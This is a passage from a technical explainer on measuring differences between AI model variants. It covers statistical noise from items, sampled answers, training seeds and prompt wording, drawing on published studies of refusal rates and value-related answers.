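The standard error grows if the items in a group tend to favour the same variant, because their deviations add up. If the items are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary formula. Miller applied the single-model version to Anthropic models' scores. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats each problem in several languages.

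Tests of values are likely to have the same problem, because a generator can easily write ten versions of one dilemma. Suppose the 500 items are 50 scenarios with ten versions each, and the differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The paired standard error rises from 1.61 to 2.2 points, and the z-score falls from 1.87 to 1.35.

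Later work has shown that paired differences can themselves cluster. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as groups and compared neighbouring models in a top ten. Adjusting for these groups had a modest effect on the variance for most pairs, but multiplied it by 31.5 for one pair with a gap of 6.6 points, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. A revised value specification could easily have the same effect by changing behaviour only on the topics it discusses.

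Whether such a pattern counts as noise depends on how the developer chose the topics. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated samples from MATH-500 (the same test as MATH500). Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. So a developer that always tests the same 16 policy areas in the same proportions doesn't need to treat the areas as a random sample. The scenarios within each area are still a sample, and their variants still need clustering.

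Clustered errors are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu built tests of 100 arithmetic problems from templates, changing the details to make new versions. The standard deviation of scores from test to test was 2.7 points with 100 templates, but 9.2 with ten templates and ten versions of each. In the ten-template case, a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clustering by resampling whole templates raised that to only 85%, because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. Qiu got closer to 95% by estimating the correlation within templates from a separate set of questions and widening the interval to match.

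### Few items or few failures

The intervals so far rely on the *central limit theorem*, or CLT, which implies that an average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept such intervals for tests with thousands of items but object to them for smaller tests. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

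That may sound tolerable, but the simulations covered every true rate from 0 to 100% equally, and the approximation is much worse for rare behaviour. Suppose variant B gives no unwanted answers on a test of 50 items. Its estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/50) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if B could never misbehave. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* instead. When there are no failures, its lower end is 0 and its upper end is

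1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. Its upper end is 7.0%. With two failures in 50, the usual formula gives an interval of −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5%.

Their paper's title refers to "a few hundred datapoints", but for safety tests the number of failures matters as much as the number of items. If a variant's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 items will find no failures 37% of the time, and the usual interval will then exclude the true rate.

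The same problem affects paired comparisons. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, avoid it by using an exact form of *McNemar's test* to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The test sets aside every item on which the two models have the same score. If the models were equally good, each remaining item would be equally likely to favour either one, and the p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Kübler and colleagues look only for deterioration, so they count only uneven splits that favour the original model, but a developer interested in either direction counts uneven splits both ways.

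For the 40 items against 25 in the running example, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.08, compared with 0.06 from the bell curve. With fewer disagreements, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Suppose that on a 50-item test A fails alone on four items and B never fails alone. The paired z-score is 2.1, which gives p = 0.04. The exact p-value is 0.125, which is the probability that a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row, 2 × (1/2)⁴. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, they must all be in the same direction.

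The choice between exact and approximate tests matters little when there are many items. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, both had false alarm rates close to the intended 5%, and the exact test missed slightly more real differences. For paired comparisons with few items, Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian calculation. It also gives the probability that one model is better, but the result depends on the developer's prior assumptions.

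### Setting the temperature to zero

A developer might try to avoid response noise by turning off random sampling. Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls this. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has computed. Lower settings favour likelier pieces of text, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest one, which is called greedy decoding.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's rates of correct answers on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, the item variance is 1/12 and the response variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every rate becomes 0 or 1. The response variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4, which equals the old total. A single run is no more precise than before, and the developer can no longer improve the precision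 by collecting more answers to each question. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from responses at temperature 0.8 and from items at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Temperature zero can also change the measured misbehavior rate. If each answer in the invented table were a single choice between complying and refusing, greedy decoding would make both variants look safe on the 75 items where each misbehaves 40% of the time, but users at temperature 1 would still get those unwanted answers.

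Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same answer twice either. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature zero the seed should make no difference, but 4.9% to 12.0% of requests still received more than one label. The judge alone caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model.

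Another likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests they handle together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Its top choice for the next piece of text changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4% where the two leading candidates were nearly tied. No top choices changed when they ran the text alone a second time, or when they batched it using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different greedy outputs by switching between two 16-bit formats, without changing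 the batch or the hardware.

One changed word can change the rest of an answer, and this has more chances to happen in a long answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models under greedy decoding with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In a common 16-bit format, the scores of one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a small set of competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500. For a model from a related family that doesn't reason at length, the standard deviations were 1.71 and 0.83 points. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation.

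The effect on an average over many items is usually small, because changes in opposite directions cancel. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on a suite of 25,282 questions, the score changed on 1.3% of them, but the average moved by only 0.02 points. On a 500-item test, the same rate of change would give a standard error of √(0.013/500), or about half a point.

The effect may be even smaller for refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) changed how requests to three small models were batched, keeping the temperature at zero. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety labels had changed. A manual review of 63 candidate changes found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a follow-up test of 55 suspect cases, standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, and software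 whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch produced none. Larsen's higher figures don't necessarily conflict with these results, because they count any change across five answers and include the judge's errors.

For most comparisons of variants, numerical noise should matter less than ordinary sampling, except when the models reason at length. It can still bias a comparison if A and B run on different hardware or in different batch sizes, so the developer should use the same setup for both. The better way to reduce response noise is to average several answers per item at the temperature users will get.

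## Differences between training runs that share a specification

With enough items and enough answers to each, a developer could learn almost exactly how often variant A's checkpoint misbehaves and how often variant B's does. That would settle whether the two checkpoints differ. It would not show that the two specifications lead to different rates, because a second training run on specification A would produce another checkpoint with its own rate.

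*Run-to-run variation* is the spread in behaviour among checkpoints trained from the same specification with different seeds. If the spread is a tenth of a point, one run per specification is enough to interpret a three-point gap, but if it is two points, the same gap is weak evidence that the specifications differ.

### What makes two runs differ

Each training update depends on the weights left by earlier batches, so two runs that train on the same examples in a different order end with different weights. *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a component that helps a fixed language model choose among answers, compared three training runs that differed only in the grouping and order of the training questions. The runs' average scores over five datasets had a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points.

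Adapters add randomness at the start of training. In LoRA, a widely used method, an adapter is the product of two small matrices. One starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and the other starts with random numbers, which determine the directions in which early training can move the model. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, the seed set both these numbers and the order of the examples, so the results cannot show which mattered more. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and a program rewards the good ones, so chance also affects which answers are available to reward.

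Fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness, because graphics processors can round the same sum differently from one run to the next. A rounding difference changes the weights, and every later adjustment starts from the changed weights. The effect can be small in a short run. *LODESTAR* reports that retraining with the same seed and data file moved the average score by 0.10 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation between seeds. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), one seed with an unusually high score produced the same score again three weeks later, although the code had changed in between.

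Two runs with the same seed can still behave differently. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) repeated a run with the same seed, partly to match the software versions of their other runs. In the repeat, the model's error on held-out examples jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps before recovering. The original run had no such jump.

When the generator writes a new dataset from the same value specification, the examples change. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), which teaches models to use unfamiliar code libraries, repeated both data generation and fine-tuning four times for each of three models. The standard deviations ranged from 0.33 to 1.49 points. This variation was small compared with the gain from training, which raised one model's score from 23.4% to 47.8%, but it would matter a lot to a developer trying to interpret a three-point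 gap.

A substitute that takes less compute is to generate one large pool of documents and draw a different sample from it for each run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did this five times for one experimental setting, keeping the amount of text the same. This method captures the variation that comes from which documents are sampled for training. But if the generator happened to write few documents about some subject, all five runs share that gap.

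### Evidence from before chat assistants

Researchers studied training randomness well before anyone fine-tuned assistants on constitutions. For the MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues ran pretraining 25 times and fine-tuned each resulting model with five seeds per task. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on such collections, which found that a new fine-tuning seed changed more of a model's individual predictions than a new pretraining seed did, but that measures of social bias shifted with the pretraining seed.

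One explanation, from work on *underspecification*, is that many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Two runs can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on individual cases or differ in measured bias. Value training seems especially prone to this, because a few thousand conversations cannot cover every situation in which the model will have to apply the values.

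*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, an early post on the AI Alignment Forum, applied a similar idea to large language models. It defines a training process as *path-dependent* if irrelevant details, such as the order of the data, change the outcome. Its author expected fine-tuning of the largest models to be path-dependent, because their pretraining ended long before they would have stopped improving. The author wrote the post in about two hours, guessing from results on smaller models, and called for experiments. None of the earlier model collections that Chang and colleagues reviewed included a model trained to refuse requests.

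### Nine points from a change of seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary when only the random seed changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions. Neither collection contained safety-related questions, but earlier work had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

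For each combination of model and dataset, they trained with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Every checkpoint responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories. A judge decided whether each request had been fulfilled, and the harmfulness score is the fraction of requests the model fulfilled.

The widest spread came from Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly. One seed gave a score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. Suppose a developer mistook these two checkpoints for variants trained on different value specifications. The standard test for two proportions pools them into one rate of 0.775 and gives

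SE = √(0.775 × 0.225 × 2/440) = 0.028

z = (0.82 − 0.73)/0.028 ≈ 3.2, so p ≈ 0.001.

The runs used the same data, settings and base model and differed only in their seed, but most readers would take the difference in their results as strong evidence that one specification was better.

These two scores are the highest and lowest of five, so a developer who trained only twice would usually see a smaller gap. If the five scores differed only through test noise, with a standard error of 2.0 points each, the gap between the highest and lowest would average 4.6 points and would reach nine about 1% of the time. Fraser and colleagues also singled out this condition as the most extreme of about 40, so the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than the 1% suggests.

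However, all five checkpoints answered the same 440 requests, which removes much of the item noise, so 2.0 points overestimates the noise. Sampling at temperature 0.7 added to the spread, but scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero. Seeds probably did change the true rates, though by less than the observed nine points.

Fraser and colleagues' main finding, that fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness for both models on both datasets, did not depend on the seed. Temperature had a smaller effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

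### How often a model refuses, and on which prompts

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They began with 75 base models of a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 text collections, or "data recipes". They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 prompts 20 times, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal or not.

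Each model then had an overall non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in this rate among the three things that differed between models:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 32% | 2.7 points |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 2.1 points |

The shares include a correction for the judge's errors, but the standard deviations don't. The shares are also rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the pretraining data.

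They also correlated each pair of models' non-refusal rates on individual prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers to each prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 for models built on the same base model, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. Changing the pretraining data therefore had a large effect on how often a model refused, but it affected which prompts the model refused only slightly more than repeating pretraining on the same data did.

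The two measures can give different results because a shift that affects all prompts equally doesn't change the correlation. If one model complies five percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their rates have a correlation of 1, but their averages differ by five points. Two models can also both comply with half of the prompts while their compliance is uncorrelated across prompts.

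Two variants fine-tuned from one base checkpoint share the same pretraining, so the 3.5 and 2.7 points in the table cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The variants also tend to fail on the same prompts, which is why pairing by item works so well for them. The 2.1 points from the safety-training seed do not cancel. The difference between two runs of the same recipe would therefore have a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points, and about a third of such pairs would differ by more than three points. This seed changed only the order of the examples, so new adapters or newly generated data could add to the spread.

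In the image classifiers discussed earlier, the runs made different mistakes but nearly the same number of them. For refusals, the measured 2.1 points must come mostly from a general shift, with some seeds producing models that were more willing to comply across the board. Chang and colleagues estimate that, apart from any overall shift, the effect of the safety-training seed on individual prompts had a standard deviation of about four points. Independent effects of that size, averaged over 3,212 prompts, would move the overall rate by less than 0.1 points. Even if many prompts were so closely related that the set amounted to only a hundred independent ones, the figure would be about 0.4. A larger test would measure the general shift more accurately but would not reduce it.

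The size of the seed effect does not depend much on the judge or the prompts. The effect's standard deviation was 1.8 points with another judge and 1.9 on harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake. The first judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, while an audit by two of the researchers suggested 28%, so these points measure how responses were labelled more than how the models behaved. The models are also small, and larger ones may vary less between seeds.

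Sharing a base checkpoint makes a comparison between two models more precise but limits how well the result generalizes to other base models. Of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, 75% also reached that failure rate in a second model on the same base, compared with 61% in a model from another pretraining run on the same data. A revised specification that fixes a set of failures on this year's base model may have fewer or different failures to fix on next year's.

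Reusing the pretraining seed does little to make the resulting models more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, on different hardware and software. Models built on these three versions had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for models whose bases used different seeds but the same data, and 0.985 for models that shared a base. Over a run that long, tiny computational differences make the results vary almost as much as a new seed does.

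A large change in the training material still shows up clearly. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public datasets and kept the same three base models, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. The correlation between models on the same base also fell, to 0.558. Differences in seed cannot account for a change of that size. Rewording one section of a constitution will usually have a much smaller effect.

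### A noise floor for each behaviour

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They call this spread a *noise floor* because a smaller difference between single runs cannot be distinguished from chance. It invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Most of the fall in the lowest run came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. The model had to label statements as true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and unknown statements stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the model had started to answer "unknown" instead of "true", and had not lost an ability. Changing the seed might similarly shift the balance between refusing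 and complying, which would fit the general shift in Chang and colleagues' models.

Other behaviours barely changed between runs. In all three, the models wrote essentially all of their reasoning in Greek, and the typical length of that reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The consistent use of Greek is less informative, because a measure at its maximum has little room to vary, but length had plenty of room. A developer therefore needs a separate noise floor for each behaviour it reports, since the noise floor for refusals does not reliably indicate the one for flattery or honesty.

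### One formula for all the noise

The formula for the paired gap covered items and sampled answers. Extending it to training runs takes two more terms. Suppose the developer trains R runs per specification, tests all of them on the same N items and collects K answers to each item from each run. If the runs are independent and equally variable under both specifications, the variance of the measured difference is

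2s_run²/R + s_diff²/N + 2s_run-item²/(RN) + 2s_resp²/(RNK).

The four standard deviations are:

- **s_run**, the spread among the true rates of runs on one specification. A run's true rate is its average over the whole pool of possible items.
- **s_diff**, the spread across items in the effect of changing the specification, averaged over runs. It is large if the revision helps on some topics and does harm on others.
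- **s_run-item**, the spread left when a run behaves differently on particular items from what its overall rate and the item's usual rate would predict. One run might be unusually strict about medical questions, for instance.
- **s_resp**, the spread of single answers from one run to one item. Its square is the response variance.

Factors of 2 appear where each specification contributes an independent error. The s_diff term has none because it already describes a difference. It also does not shrink as R grows, because all the runs answer the same items.

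The first term contains neither N nor K, so adding items or answers cannot shrink it. If s_run is 2 points and the developer trains each variant once, the standard error is at least √(2 × 2²) = 2.83 points. Even on an infinitely long test, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × 2.83, or about 5.5 points, to pass the usual 95% threshold.

The 12% and 9% of the running example look quite different in this light. Their paired standard error of 1.61 points covered only the last three terms. Adding the first gives

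√(2.83² + 1.61²) = 3.25 points,

and the z-score falls from 1.87 to 0.92, for a p-value of 0.36.

The table below shows how the error would change under other designs if s_run is 2 points. Half of the item part of the paired variance in the invented example is assumed to come from s_diff and half from s_run-item, because one run per specification is not enough to separate them. Variances are in squared percentage points.

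| Runs per specification | Items | Answers per item | Variance from s_run | Variance from the other terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.03 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 points |

Four training runs, each tested on the original 500 items, require only 2,000 answers per specification and reduce the error far more than 50,000 answers from a single run. They may still cost more overall, depending on the price of training.

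To use the formula, a developer needs an estimate of s_run. The standard deviation of the observed scores is slightly too large because it includes test noise, but the developer can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to testing. In the Greek study, the item-sampling error was about 1.7 points, so subtracting all of its variance would reduce the standard deviation from 4.4 points to √(4.4² − 1.7²), or 4.1 points. That removes too much, because the three runs were tested on the same items and shared part of the item noise. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having only three runs. Pant and colleagues point out that, with three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one.

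### Treating each run as one observation

A simple way to account for run-to-run variation is to average each run's scores on the shared items, then compare the averages from specification A with those from specification B. Five runs per specification then give ten observations, whether the test has 500 items or 50,000.

*Welch's test* divides the difference between the two averages by a standard error computed from the runs:

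t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/R_A + s_B²/R_B),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations among the runs on each specification. Because a few runs give only a rough estimate of these, the test compares t with a wider curve than the normal one. The width depends on the *degrees of freedom*:

(a + b)² / (a²/(R_A − 1) + b²/(R_B − 1)), with a = s_A²/R_A and b = s_B²/R_B.

With three runs per specification, Welch's t-test has between 2 and 4 degrees of freedom. For significance at the 0.05 level, t must exceed 2.8 at 4 degrees of freedom and 4.3 at 2, compared with 1.96 for the normal curve.

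*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards, for accuracy or for faithful reasoning, and measured how far each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Three seeds with the accuracy reward gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 (mean 0.029), and three with the faithfulness reward gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 (mean 0.084). The difference between the means is not statistically significant (Welch's t is 1.0 with 2.3 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.4). Yet each run showed a statistically significant effect when the researchers tested it alone, including the run with the negative effect, so testing a single checkpoint thoroughly would have produced a confident answer that depended on the seed.

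Welch's test allows the two specifications to have different spreads, which the better-known version of the t-test does not. This matters because a change to the training data can affect consistency without affecting the average. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* compared two settings for the randomness of generated practice examples, with three seeds each. The settings averaged 21.2 and 20.8, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 2.1. The three seeds of the less consistent setting scored 30.3, 17.1 and 16.2. A researcher who ran only the first of those seeds would have reported an improvement of more than nine points over the other setting's average.

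There are too few runs to check the Welch test's assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. The Greek scores, two near 76 and one at 68.7, could come from a recipe that usually works and occasionally fails, which would not produce a bell curve. An *exact permutation test* avoids the assumption. If the specification made no difference, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and every way of dividing the runs into two equal groups would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

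There are 20 ways to split six runs into two labelled groups of three. If every run on specification B scores higher than every run on specification A, only that split and the one with the labels swapped are as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. Three runs per specification therefore cannot reach 0.05 on this test, however large the difference. With four runs per specification, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

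*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that three runs per method can be enough to tell two training methods apart when the noise is small. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training a small model to repair faulty computer programs, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data. One method repaired 18.9% of programs in a single step and the other 13.9%, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.57 and 0.03 points. On the four measures reported, the averages were 7.1 to 12.4 standard deviations apart, and the worst run of the better method always beat the best run of the other. Welch's test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. The permutation test gave 0.10 every time, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, that is the lowest value it can give with three runs per method, so it is not evidence that the methods are equal.

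The gap in their study was about five points, no larger than many gaps that disappear when models are retrained. If the standard deviation were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, a five-point gap between two groups of three runs would give a t-statistic of only 1.4. The same gap can be overwhelming evidence of a difference in one experiment and weak evidence in another, so readers can't judge it by its size alone.

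### Which runs count as separate

Run-level tests assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share something random are not. If a developer generates two datasets from specification B and trains five seeds on each, it has ten checkpoints, but any peculiarity of a dataset affects five of them together. Chang and colleagues give a formula for the same problem with base models. Adapted to datasets, with D datasets per specification and M seeds on each, the variance of a specification's average is

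s_data²/D + s_seed²/(DM),

leaving aside test noise. If both standard deviations were 1 point, two datasets with five seeds each would give a variance of 0.6, three times the 0.2 that the developer would calculate by treating the ten checkpoints as independent. In Chang and colleagues' own data, two base models with one safety-training run each gave a more precise average than one base model with four, though the intervals for the two estimates overlapped.

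The simplest solution is to generate a new dataset and choose a new seed for every run. If the runs already exist, the developer can average those that share a dataset or keep only one from each. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) kept one fine-tuning seed for each of the 25 MultiBERTs pretraining runs instead of treating all 125 fine-tuned models as independent. On all three tasks it examined, the variance among the 25 was within 20% of the variance among the 125.

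### Resampling runs and items together

A test on run averages still leaves out error from the choice of items. All the runs answered the same items, so if those items happen to favour specification B, every B run benefits and the spread among runs doesn't reflect this error. Item-level intervals account for the choice of items but leave out variation between training runs, because they treat the trained checkpoints as fixed.

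Pant and colleagues published both kinds of interval for the same comparisons. They fine-tuned several models with three seeds each and tested them on 1,000 items. On one measure of text quality, the Gemma model scored 1.59 points below the Qwen model. The interval from resampling items ran from −2.01 to −1.14, which excludes zero, but Welch's interval from the seeds ran from −3.58 to 0.40, which includes it. Pant and colleagues note that neither interval covers both sources of variation. On another measure, the probability the models gave to the reference answers, both kinds of interval excluded zero for every pair of models. Training noise was therefore large for one measure and negligible for the other, as in the Greek study.

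Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for variation across both training runs and items. In each round, the program randomly draws R runs trained on specification A, allowing repeats, and does the same for B. It also draws N items, allowing repeats, and scores all the chosen runs on the same items so that the comparison stays paired. Then it recomputes the difference between A and B. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the items come in groups, the program should draw whole groups.

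The method works poorly with very few runs. Three runs allow only ten distinct selections per specification, and resampling them understates the run-to-run variance by a third on average. This makes the part of the error that comes from training about 18% too small. A developer with three runs per specification should therefore report Welch's interval alongside the resampled one, and list the score of every run so that readers can see a collapsed run or an outlier.

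## Sensitivity to prompt wording and context

So far, variants A and B have answered each item in one wording and under one set of surrounding instructions, though the developer could reasonably have chosen others. *Prompt sensitivity* is a change in measured behaviour caused by a difference that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, a new order of answer options, a different layout or a reworded *system prompt* (the instructions a developer places before the user's first message).

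Researchers first documented the problem on tests with right and wrong answers. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Their most striking result, quoted in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, was a 76-point spread in accuracy from formatting alone. But a change in wording can shift both models' scores a lot without changing the gap between them.

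### When the wording changes the gap

Suppose the developer writes five versions of the instructions that introduce each item and tests both variants on the same 500 items under each version. The rates of unwanted answers below are invented.

| Wording | A's rate | B's rate | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 8% | +6 |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | +1 |
| 3 | 19% | 21% | −2 |
| 4 | 12% | 7% | +5 |
| 5 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
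| Average | 14% | 12% | +2 |

Wording 3 draws many more unwanted answers from both variants than wording 2 does. A paired comparison removes that shared shift, provided both variants get the same wording. It can't remove an *interaction*, where a wording affects one variant more than the other. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, write the score of model m under prompt p on run r as

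Y = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε,

where μ is the overall average, α_m the model's own effect, β_p the prompt's effect on all models, (αβ)_mp the interaction and ε the noise from sampled answers. Subtracting B's score from A's under the same prompt cancels μ and β_p. The interaction remains, and here it is large enough to reverse the sign of the gap.

A developer who had tried only wording 1 would have had a 6-point gap with a paired standard error of about 1.6 points, as in the earlier example. The z-score of 3.75 looks decisive. Across all five wordings, however, the gaps have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.4/√5, or about 1.5. Five gaps leave four degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval is

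2.0 ± 2.78 × 1.5, or roughly −2.2 to 6.2.

It includes zero. Random variation in the answers explains little of the spread in the gaps. With the response noise assumed earlier, it would produce a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, which leaves about 3.1 points for differences between wordings.

### A sample of wordings or a fixed list

The standard error of 1.5 treats the five wordings as a random sample of all the ways the developer might have asked. That suits a claim about users in general, whose wordings will go beyond those five. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires that wordings treated this way all measure the same thing, with the same task, item content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. So a prompt that asks for a single letter and one that asks for a paragraph don't belong in the same sample.

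A researcher who tests a few stimuli and treats them as if they were the only ones that matter commits what psychologists call the *fixed-effect fallacy*. Haase and colleagues apply the term to judging a prompt by a single answer, and it applies equally to judging a model by a single prompt.

If a company ships its assistant with exactly five system prompts, there are no others to generalise to, so differences among the five gaps no longer count as sampling error. Only the items and the sampled answers contribute error. With the noise assumed earlier, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 1.0, which puts the 2-point gap at the threshold of significance. The company should still look at each prompt separately, because customers who get wording 3 would be slightly worse off with B.

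A fixed list of wordings can also rule out a specific objection. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that when models were asked "what if" questions about gender and race, their moral verdicts shifted against a person more often than in the person's favour. The researchers tried other wordings of the question to check that this did not depend on one phrasing. The asymmetry held in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, but its size varied, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than for any particular estimate of its size.

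Even a random sample of paraphrases may not represent the prompts that users write. Developers usually have a model write the paraphrases, and *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could make questions easier by standardising the language. In its tests, such paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.4 points on average, while typos and other word-level changes lowered it by up to 6.5. Testing only with clean paraphrases therefore reveals little about how a model responds to users who type badly.

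### Evidence from questions about values

Answers to questions about values might be especially sensitive to how the question is posed, since a model has no correct answer to settle on. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models at temperature zero. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number, and placed all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in how people answered the same survey.

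In an indirect test of values, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the average preference on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale that forced a choice, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option. They conclude that much of the finding is due to how the question was asked. But adding a neutral option changes the question as well as its format. A forced choice can show which option a model favours when it can't stay neutral, and a developer might care about that too. It is better to treat the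 two scales as separate conditions than as two samples of one measurement.

Comparisons between variants can still be reliable even if changing the prompt shifts each model's results. If reversing the order of the options moves A and B by the same 0.15, the difference between them stays the same.

Milder rewording often has a much smaller effect. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three frontier models clinical cases in which the decision depended on ethical values, then reworded the phrases expressing those values. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual decision. This was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% that differed when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Reversing the ethical content changed decisions far more often.

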